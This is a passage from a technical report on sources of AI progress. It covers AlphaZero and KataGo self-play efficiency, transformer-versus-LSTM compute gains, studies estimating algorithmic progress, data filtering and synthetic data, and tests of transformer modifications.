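In 2018 Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same method to three games in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero used AlphaGo Zero's convolutional residual architecture for all three, changing only the inputs and outputs to suit each game's board and moves. The architecture fits Go well because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. It fits chess less well because a queen can cross the whole board in one move and pawns move in only one direction.

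AlphaZero beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games, and won 91.2% of its games against the leading shogi program, Elmo. It also won 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. That version had learned from rotated and reflected copies of each position, which AlphaZero did not use, but AlphaZero processed twice as many positions per training step.

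DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. It used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network, for 9 hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go. If all the game-generating chips ran throughout, the Go training took about 178 chip-years, but *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives a figure of 41 chip-years.

Wu's own program, KataGo, surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about 1.4 GPU-years of training instead of 74, a reduction by a factor of about 50. Changes to both the network's design and its training contributed. One design change, global pooling, gives the network a summary of the whole board at several layers, and Wu found that it made training 1.6 times as efficient. Removing exploratory moves from the search results before the network learned from them improved efficiency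 by a factor of 1.25, and training the network to predict the opponent's reply as well improved it by a factor of 1.3. Multiplied together, the factors for these two training changes also come to about 1.6.

### Why self-play worked, and where it may not

Self-play depended on several properties of these games. The rules are exact, so the search can work out the position that follows any sequence of moves without trying it in the real world. Every finished game has a definite result, which a program can determine without human judgement. Games can also be generated quickly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate as it does.

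Few practical tasks have all of these properties. A chemistry experiment has a measurable result, but a laboratory cannot repeat it millions of times in a day. Language models can use reinforcement learning on mathematical problems with checkable answers, but essays and advice cannot be scored in a comparable way. In *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* (Nature, 2017), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said that real-world applications would require learning from less data and experience.

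DeepMind's own account of the project, *AlphaZero* (2018), notes that AI systems that are very strong at one task often fail when the task changes slightly. Even in Go, a program trained by self-play can have weaknesses that it never exploits when playing itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) demonstrated this by training an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo.

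## Language models: the change from recurrent networks to the transformer

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. The transformer, which can process all the tokens in a passage at once, replaced them within a few years. Later experiments compared the two designs on the same text. The transformer's advantage grew with training compute, from about 8-fold in small tests to an estimated several hundredfold at the compute levels of 2023.

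### How a recurrent network reads

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, as its memory of the text so far. At each token it combines the old state with the new token:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, h_t is the state after that token, and f is a function with the same weights at every position. The network predicts the next token from h_t, so anything it uses from earlier text has to fit in the state.

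In a simple recurrent network, information from early words soon fades. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and reduces this problem with gates. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each token to control what stays in memory. In a common version, which Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues describe in *ParaRNN* (2025), each memory value c follows the rule

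c_t = g × c_(t−1) + (1 − g) × z_t

where g is the gate and z_t is a candidate value based on the new token. If the old value is 0.8, the candidate is −0.5 and the gate is 0.9, the new value is 0.67. A gate that stays at 0.9 for 50 tokens leaves only 0.5% of the original value, while a gate of 0.99 leaves about 60%. An LSTM can therefore learn to keep information for a long time. But what it keeps depends only on the text up to that point, before the later words that might make the information useful.

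Recurrence also makes training slow. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the network needs the hidden state h_1 to compute h_2, and h_2 to compute h_3. A graphics processor can do thousands of calculations at once, but only if none depends on another's result. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many chips are available. Developers can train on many passages at once, but the chips' memory limits how many, especially when the passages are long.

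### How attention works

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence to connect positions in the text.

For each position, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the information that the position needs, the key represents what the position has to offer, and the value is the content it passes on. The score between positions i and j is

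s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where q_i · k_j is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the query and key, and d is the length of each list. The network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_k e^(s_ik)

The output at position i is the average of the values, weighted by these weights. For example, in "The keys that she left on the table were", if "keys" gets a score of 3 at the position of "were" and the other eight words, including "were" itself, get 0, "keys" receives about 72% of the weight.

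A transformer connects "were" to "keys" in one step. In a recurrent network, the information has to pass through every word in between, so the number of steps grows with distance, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out. The shorter path makes it easier for a transformer to use distant parts of a long text.

Within a transformer layer, the calculation for one position does not depend on the result for any other, so the hardware can process all positions at once. During training the whole passage is already available, so the network can predict the next token at every position in one parallel pass. A mask stops each position from attending to later tokens, which include the one it has to predict. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network also adds position information to each token. The original transformer set a new record for translation quality after as little as twelve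 hours of training on eight graphics processors.

Transformers use long contexts well, but the number of token pairs they compare grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the computation for attention by 100, while a recurrent network's computation rises only by a factor of 10.

Compute-equivalent gain leaves out much of the benefit of parallel training because it counts operations, not the time they take. Danieli and colleagues at Apple developed a way to train recurrent networks in parallel and measured speed-ups of up to 665 times over step-by-step processing. Without such a method, a very large LSTM would probably have taken too long to train even if it had matched the transformer's efficiency per FLOP.

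### A statistical estimate of progress

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly pretraining methods improved between 2012 and 2023. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and 231 of the models had enough information to use. They then fitted formulas of the form

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

where L is the loss, and N_eff and D_eff are the numbers of parameters and training tokens multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A later model therefore counts as if it were larger and had more data.

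Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7.5 months, across the versions of the formula they tried. They reported a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, which corresponds to 14.4 halvings in nine years. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is very wide, at about 2 to 22 months. Halving every 22 months would give a gain of about 30-fold over the nine years, while halving every 2 months would give more than 10^16-fold. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the fast end of the range, and they did not directly observe a saving as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

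"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" attributes 60% to 95% of performance gains to larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. The share from better algorithms was about 32% between a recurrent network from 2012 and a transformer from 2018, and lower in comparisons with later models.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer itself gave a gain of 9.6 at 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, and 8.4 at 10^22 FLOP. These figures are close partly because the formula lets the transformer reduce the loss by a fixed percentage but gives every architecture the same exponents, so the gain can hardly change with scale. They also tried formulas whose exponents changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well. The published results were therefore not enough to establish whether newer methods had a larger advantage at larger scales.

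The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this could bias the result. If developers with better methods use less data, because they can beat their rivals without more, their good results make data look less useful than it is, and the formula credits too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If they use more data, the formula credits too little to time. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, Whitfill obtained an estimate of 93% when better methods went with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they went with more (a correlation of 0.5).

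Whitfill also compared the exponent for data in Ho and colleagues' results, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from experiments that held the methods fixed. On a first pass, the difference implies that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress by a factor of nine. Over the whole period, correcting for this would reduce the gain of 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. The correction is probably too large, because researchers have directly measured gains greater than that. Whitfill also acknowledged that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. But a co-author of the original study, writing for Epoch AI, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers choose the compute or the algorithms themselves.

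### Experiments with small models

In experiments of this kind, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They used the same web text and tokeniser for both, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

The first experiment replaced the newer components of a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters with older ones, one at a time. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a network within a steady range, and applying it before each block of calculations instead of after made training 1.87 times as efficient. A newer way to represent word positions improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

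The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a loss of 5.3, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The difference comes from the later refinements, whose separate gains multiply to more than their combined 1.33-fold gain. Dividing 7.9 by 1.33 leaves a roughly 6-fold gain for the change from the LSTM to an early transformer.

A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so these language models were very weak. Gundlach and colleagues also included estimated factors from other studies of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers, which raised the total to about 76. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 was still 290 times as large.

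To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues measured how the loss fell as compute grew. For each design, the loss minus a floor of 1.9 was roughly proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute.

The exponent a was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Since 0.093 divided by 0.067 is 1.39, the LSTM's compute must grow as the 1.39th power of the modern transformer's to match its performance. The transformer's gain therefore grows as the 0.39th power of its compute, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase. A 7.9-fold gain at about 10^15 FLOP becomes a 19-fold gain at 10^16, close to the 20-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues report for that scale.

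Nearly all of the change in slope came with the switch from the LSTM to the early transformer. The later refinements raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093, and replacing the optimiser also had little effect on it.

### The gain at 2023 scale

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the compute of a leading model in 2023. The early transformer's gain over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so it grows from 6-fold to about 1,300-fold over about seven such increases.

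Part of that gain came from a better balance between model size and data. The early transformer in the experiments had plenty of data for its size, as under the Chinchilla rule, while developers before 2022 followed the Kaplan rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference with a formula from the Chinchilla study:

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

The first term is the error from limited model size, and the second is the error from limited data. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives errors of about 0.09 for size and 0.43 for data, so most of the avoidable loss comes from too little data. The Chinchilla rule gives 0.19 and 0.24, a lower total. It would match the Kaplan rule's loss with only 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency. By the same formulas, the gain is about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 18-fold at 10^24 FLOP.

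Dividing 1,300 by 3.7 leaves a factor of about 350 for the change in architecture. The last factor, 2.6, covers improvements that Gundlach and colleagues treated as equally useful at every scale. It is close to the product of 1.33 for later refinements and 2 for mixture of experts.

| Change | Type | Gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | Architecture | 352 | 72% |
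| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | Training | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements | Mostly architecture | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | | about 3,400 | 100% |

These figures come from the current text of Gundlach and colleagues' study. Its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. In both versions, changes whose gain depends on scale account for nearly 90% of the logarithmic total.

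The comparison between recurrent networks and transformers is the strongest evidence that a new architecture can account for a large share of progress. Both kinds of network learned from the same text, and the difference between their curves came mainly from their architecture. In image recognition, when researchers separated the effects of training and architecture, training changes accounted for roughly half to three quarters of the improvement.

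But the gain would have stayed small without the growth in compute. At 10^16 FLOP, all the measured improvements together give about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew after 2017 mainly because developers used it in larger training runs. Forethought makes the same point with figures from the study's first version, in which the total gain by 2025 was 21,400-fold but would have been only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

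Ho and colleagues note that the transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute effectively. If so, some of the progress they attribute to scaling would not have happened without the new architecture.

### Uncertainty in the extrapolation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats Gundlach and colleagues' results as conclusive evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size is much less certain.

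The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slope change the estimate greatly. Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and varied the difference between the exponents by 25% up and down. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the transformer and the rebalancing of size and data still accounted for most of it.

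Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs. But they cite a translation study that found little difference in how transformers and mixed LSTM-transformer designs improved with more data.

The LSTM may also have been trained with worse settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues started from a strong 2017 recipe, tuned the learning rate and checked that a second layer did not help. However, they sent the LSTM's error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could attend across passages of 128. This may have made it harder for the LSTM to learn connections between distant words. On the other hand, 128 tokens is very short by modern standards, and Ho and colleagues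 note that tests with more than 1,000 tokens may show a larger advantage for transformers.

The experiments also did not test the effect of better data, because both designs used the same training text. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total of 3,360, and better data could account for some or all of the difference. If better data accounted for all of it, the transformer's share of the logarithmic gain would fall from 72% to 59%. Patel and Han's later experiments support a large role for data, but the 22,000 figure is too uncertain to be a reliable target for the total.

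### Newer recurrent networks

Experiments with newer recurrent networks suggest that the old LSTM's disadvantage was not due to recurrence alone. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose memory updates can run in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well above the 2023 level to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated.

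The xLSTM models had a lower loss than the transformers for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude. Beck and colleagues' explanation is that the recurrent operation needs less compute, which leaves more for a larger network. But they trained both designs with a recipe adapted from earlier xLSTM work, which may have favoured xLSTM. The transformers also used a standard 2023 design without mixture of experts.

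Danieli and colleagues stayed closer to the original LSTM. Their training method treats the states at all positions as unknowns in one system of equations. It starts with a guess for every state, then corrects all the guesses together. Three rounds of correction were enough for the networks they tested. Their modified LSTM with 6.8 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 9.16, slightly better than the 9.55 of a transformer of similar size.

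Danieli and colleagues built this LSTM by replacing the transformer's attention with recurrent units and keeping the surrounding layers. They also added components from Mamba, another recent alternative to the transformer, and simplified the LSTM so that each memory value updates separately. Gundlach and colleagues tested a plain one-layer LSTM without the surrounding layers or these other changes. The estimated 352-fold gain therefore comes from the transformer's whole design, and attention may account for only part of it.

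### The choice of baseline

The transformer's 72% share depends on using the LSTM as the starting point. The choice of baseline affects both how credit is divided between architecture and training and how fast progress appears to be.

Measured from an early transformer trained with the Kaplan rule, the total gain at 2023 scale is only 3.7 × 2.6, or about 9.6. The factor of 3.7 comes from rebalancing model size and data, a training change, which accounts for 58% of the logarithmic gain. This figure covers efficiency but not growth in compute. When Ho and colleagues included that growth, they attributed about 93% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and OpenAI's GPT-3 to a larger model and more data.

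## Language models: more compute and better data on a similar design

After the transformer replaced recurrent networks, developers improved language models for several years mainly by training larger transformers on more text. The best-known example is OpenAI's step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-3 in 2020. In later experiments at fixed compute, the choice of text also made a large difference. In small models, better text helped more than all the changes to the model recipe combined.

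### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's architecture, except that in alternate layers each position attended only to nearby tokens, which reduced the computation.

The training text changed more than the design. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a public reconstruction of that collection has about 9 billion tokens. For GPT-3, it combined an expanded version of the collection with books, English Wikipedia and 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It had cut the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, keeping pages that resembled sources it trusted. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated at 6 FLOP per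 parameter per token.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without adjusting its weights for each task. In zero-shot tests, the prompt contained at most an instruction. In few-shot tests, it also contained worked examples, usually 10 to 100.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions), % correct | 4 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage), score out of 100 | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
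| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), perplexity | 8.63 | 3.00 | 1.92 |

GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, when given worked examples. This beat the 68.0% scored by a system that was trained for the task and could look up documents. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to pick up tasks from a few examples.

The table does not isolate the effect of scale, because the two models learned from different text. But OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, so the differences within this series come from size and the compute that goes with it. The 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions, while the full GPT-3 solved 100% of the additions and 98.9% of the subtractions. On three-digit addition, accuracy rose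 from under 10% to 80.2%. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions.

The loss kept falling along nearly the same smooth curve that researchers had measured at smaller scales, with no comparable jump. GPT-3 still did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never unscramble a word spelled backwards.

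Five years after GPT-3, developers could get much more from the same compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored substantially higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. However, gpt-oss-20b had newer data, a mixture-of-experts design and extensive post-training, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

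### Changing only the text

To measure the effect of data, researchers have to keep the architecture, training settings and compute the same. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) did this by fixing a transformer recipe at each of five scales, from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and varying the training text. It used a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl.

Models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four existing public datasets, scored between 34.2 and 36.9, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The best filter that Li and colleagues tested at this size raised the score to 41.0. It was a simple classifier they trained to recognise answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. After basic cleaning had removed most of the pool, it kept the top 10% of the remaining pages. When they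 used Wikipedia as the example of good text instead, the same kind of classifier led to a score of only 35.7.

Li and colleagues also tested adding curated sources such as Wikipedia and books, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. This raised the score of a weakly filtered dataset by 2.2 points but lowered the score of their own best-filtered dataset by 1.6.

DataComp-LM's final 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much training compute. Better data probably doesn't explain all of that difference in compute, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model of that size, and training for that long brings diminishing returns.

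Datasets ranked similarly at different scales, with a correlation of 0.89 between the scores of the smallest models and those of the 7-billion-parameter models. Li and colleagues did not test larger models.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han varied the model recipe as well as the data, using one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web collection.

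For each combination and compute budget, they trained models of several sizes and used the loss on held-out text from the same dataset to find the best size. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 66% of their product and recipes for 34%.

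The 3.7-fold gain reflects changes to both architecture and training. Between GPT-2 and OLMo 2, developers changed the architecture's normalisation, activation function and way of representing word positions. They also changed how models are trained, including the optimiser, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. The experiment left out some gains, because Patel and Han used the same tokeniser and context length throughout and OLMo 2 does not use a mixture of experts.

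The 12.0-fold gain likewise covers only some kinds of data improvement. Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, so the gain mainly reflects better extraction and filtering of web pages. The gain also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile is larger and more varied than OpenWebText but did worse in the experiment. Patel and Han suggest that its research papers, code, patents and legal opinions helped little with the multiple-choice questions. They expect that coding or problem-solving benchmarks would have given very different figures.

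### Why the gains do not multiply

The two gains multiply to a factor of about 44. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with the 2025 recipe and data, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years. Even the upper end of their error range, 1.65 times a year, gives about 20 times.

This seems to conflict with their finding that adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores, but both can be true. If the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, their compute gains might be expected to multiply. However, the conversion from points to compute depends on how quickly each model improves with scale, so scores can add up even when compute gains do not multiply.

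Suppose better data adds 7 points, a better recipe adds 4, and the two together add 11, so their effects on the score don't interact. If each doubling of compute adds 2 points, the data gain is equivalent to 3.5 doublings (11 times the compute), the recipe gain to 2 doublings (4 times), and the combined gain to 5.5 doublings (45 times). But if the combined model gains 2.8 points per doubling, its 11-point lead is equivalent to only 3.9 doublings, or 15 times the compute.

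Patel and Han do not explain the gap, and noise may also contribute. The 88% figure comes from training at a budget of about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, with only one run for each of the 49 combinations. A formula can fit most of these combinations well and still be wrong about the one that pairs the newest recipe with the newest data.

The gap affects how much of the gain to credit to better data. If the total gain is a factor of 15 and both separate gains are measured from the 2019 starting point, better data contributes a factor of 12 when it is added before the better recipe but only about 4 when it is added after. Its share of the logarithmic gain is then 92% or 52%, averaging 72%. Data contributes more than the recipe in either order, but how much more is uncertain.

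### What small experiments miss

The largest compute budget in the experiment was about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's training compute, and Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less in larger models. Poor pages take up capacity that better pages could have used, which matters more in a small network because it can store less.

Leading developers also train models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends for models of that size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A strictly filtered dataset would run out during such training, and repeating it dozens of times would probably work less well than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

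The experiment may also undervalue design work. Patel and Han think design changes mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible. As networks, text lengths and groups of chips grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long. A design change that prevents a failure at 10^25 FLOP may bring no gain at 10^19, just as residual connections barely helped an 18-layer image network but made much deeper ones trainable.

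### The argument that most progress comes from data

Before this experiment, the researcher Beren Millidge had argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Millidge's example is Qwen3, a family of Chinese models from 2025 that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes most of the difference to training data that more closely resemble the tasks in benchmarks. But Qwen3 was also trained on more data, so the example does not show how much of the improvement came from the data's quality and how much from its quantity.

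Developers' spending is consistent with a large role for data. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. However, some of this money pays for reinforcement learning tasks, which are part of post-training.

Epoch AI accepts that data quality is important but is not convinced that it explains the speed of progress. Some researchers tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or by distillation and still found very fast improvement. But Epoch AI also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data could explain more easily than design changes whose benefits depend on scale.

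*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, reaches a similar conclusion by examining nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small language model. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. The essay divides this roughly 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient software and 8 for better data. The total comes from measured costs, but the division is a guess. Like Patel and Han's later results, it gives data a larger role than learning algorithms.

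A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the essay relies on Gundlach and colleagues, who tested only a few of the field's many innovations. It lists about 15 others, including the Muon optimiser, which it credits with a gain of about 2x, compared with 1.1x to 1.7x in the controlled comparisons of optimisers.

The reply also cites Gopher, a DeepMind model family from 2021. With about a tenth of the compute, Gopher matched two open model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a test of common sense. None of the three used distillation or synthetic data, and no published algorithm clearly accounted for the difference. But the essay's author pointed out that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the result. Unpublished methods or better settings could also explain it.

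Researchers disagree partly because they measure progress differently. Ho and colleagues used loss, as did Gundlach and colleagues, while Patel and Han used benchmarks, and better data can improve one without improving the other. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on web text that a classifier had selected for its resemblance to a high-quality collection. Stricter selection generally improved accuracy on school science questions. But for most of the high-quality collections they tried, it eventually increased the loss on the collection itself, sometimes above that of a model trained on unfiltered web text.

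Their explanation is that the classifier favours pages that differ from ordinary web text, so it selects pages similar to only part of the high-quality collection. That part happens to be the most useful for the benchmarks. Studies based on loss can miss this kind of gain, and a regulator that judged a model's capability by its pretraining loss could miss it too.

### Filtering in larger models

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows how much the value of filtering depends on the benchmark. Its method, BETR, ranks web pages by their similarity to the practice questions of chosen benchmarks. Across ten tests, its compute gain over unfiltered data averaged 4.7x, but ranged from 10.4x on easy science questions to 1.8x on identifying what pronouns refer to.

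A 7-billion-parameter model trained on data chosen for the ten tests scored higher on those tests than one trained with Li and colleagues' filter (66.5 against 64.8), but lower on 39 other benchmarks (44.2 against 46.3). Some of the measured gains from better data may therefore come from a closer match between the training data and popular tests.

The best strictness also changed with scale. At about 10^20 FLOP, models did best with the top 3% of the text, while the fitted curves favoured the top 30% at 10^23 FLOP. The researchers summarised the trend as

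F = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of text to keep and C is the training compute in FLOP. Every ten-thousandfold increase in compute thus multiplies the share to keep by ten. If the formula held at much larger scales, F would reach 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and filtering would no longer help. The researchers warn that the true curve may bend before then. They also found that the best filter loosened much more slowly when they trained models of a fixed size on more and more text, which is closer to how developers train models for commercial use.

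In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) estimated a far higher crossover point. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Li and colleagues' pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for many passes over the text. On the smallest sample, the least capable models did better with filtered text. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the whole sample than on any of five filtered versions.

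Large models could even learn from badly damaged text. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with randomly shuffled words to the training data, a 330-million-parameter model reached a lower loss than it had without them. They attribute this to the information that scrambled text still contains about which words occur together. If a page names France and Paris, a model can learn that the two are connected even when the words are out of order.

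With a larger text sample, a model needed more training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes over the 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would start to give better results at about 10^30 FLOP. They estimated that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less.

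The two crossover points, 4 × 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP, differ by a factor of 25,000, but they describe different choices. The BETR formula comes from an already cleaned collection, while Mohri and colleagues started with raw Common Crawl, including spam and broken pages. They also measured loss instead of benchmark scores and allowed for repeated passes over the data. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the experiments. Together they suggest that strict selection among reasonably clean pages may help less at today's largest scales, while removing the worst pages still saves compute.

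### Synthetic text

Strict filtering leaves little text. Keeping the top 10% of Nemotron-CC, a large public web collection, yields 630 billion tokens, while developers of commercial models typically train on more than 15 trillion. Developers can make up some of the shortfall by having language models write new text.

Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion from web pages that a language model rephrased. The model rewrote the best pages in five different styles and the worst pages once. In the BETR experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Nemotron-CC without further filtering averaged 64.9 on the ten tests, compared with 63.3 for one trained on a web collection without the rephrased text. The 1.6-point difference is only weak evidence that synthetic data helps, because Nemotron-CC also had fewer duplicate pages and was cleaned differently.

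Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's argument, because they could let a model reach some capabilities with far less training compute. As with DistilBERT, that saving doesn't count the compute used for the model that writes the text. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, but they consider its value an important open question, since developers can improve a fixed supply of web text only so far.

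## Changes to the transformer since 2017

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer since 2017. In controlled tests, most of them made little difference to what a model could do with a given amount of compute. Mixture of experts is the main exception, with estimated gains ranging from 2-fold to more than 20-fold. Newer forms of attention have mostly reduced the computing resources needed to process long texts.

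### Do published improvements carry over?

Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published modifications in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They added each one to a standard transformer with 223 million parameters and trained each modified model with the same code, data and settings. They compared the models' loss and their results on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

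Most of the modifications did not help. Those that did were mainly small changes, such as a different activation function, or changes that added parameters or made the model slower. Some of the helpful changes, including mixture of experts, had first appeared in the code used for the test. To check for mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review their code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. The fixed settings may still have disadvantaged some designs.

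Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar test on 19 mostly newer modifications. Their models had 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on 23 billion tokens with almost exactly equal compute. They trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds to see how much scores varied by chance. Only two modifications were clearly better than the unmodified model on a set of 12 benchmarks, by 0.9 and 0.7 points, while five were clearly worse. The modification that gained 0.7 points failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

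However, a design can fail a test with fixed settings and still work after more engineering. Hyper-connections, a wider version of the residual connection, lowered the score by 2 points in this test and failed to train at the larger size. The Chinese company DeepSeek also found them unstable in networks with many layers. According to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company fixed this by limiting how the connections mix signals, and it used the modified connections in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

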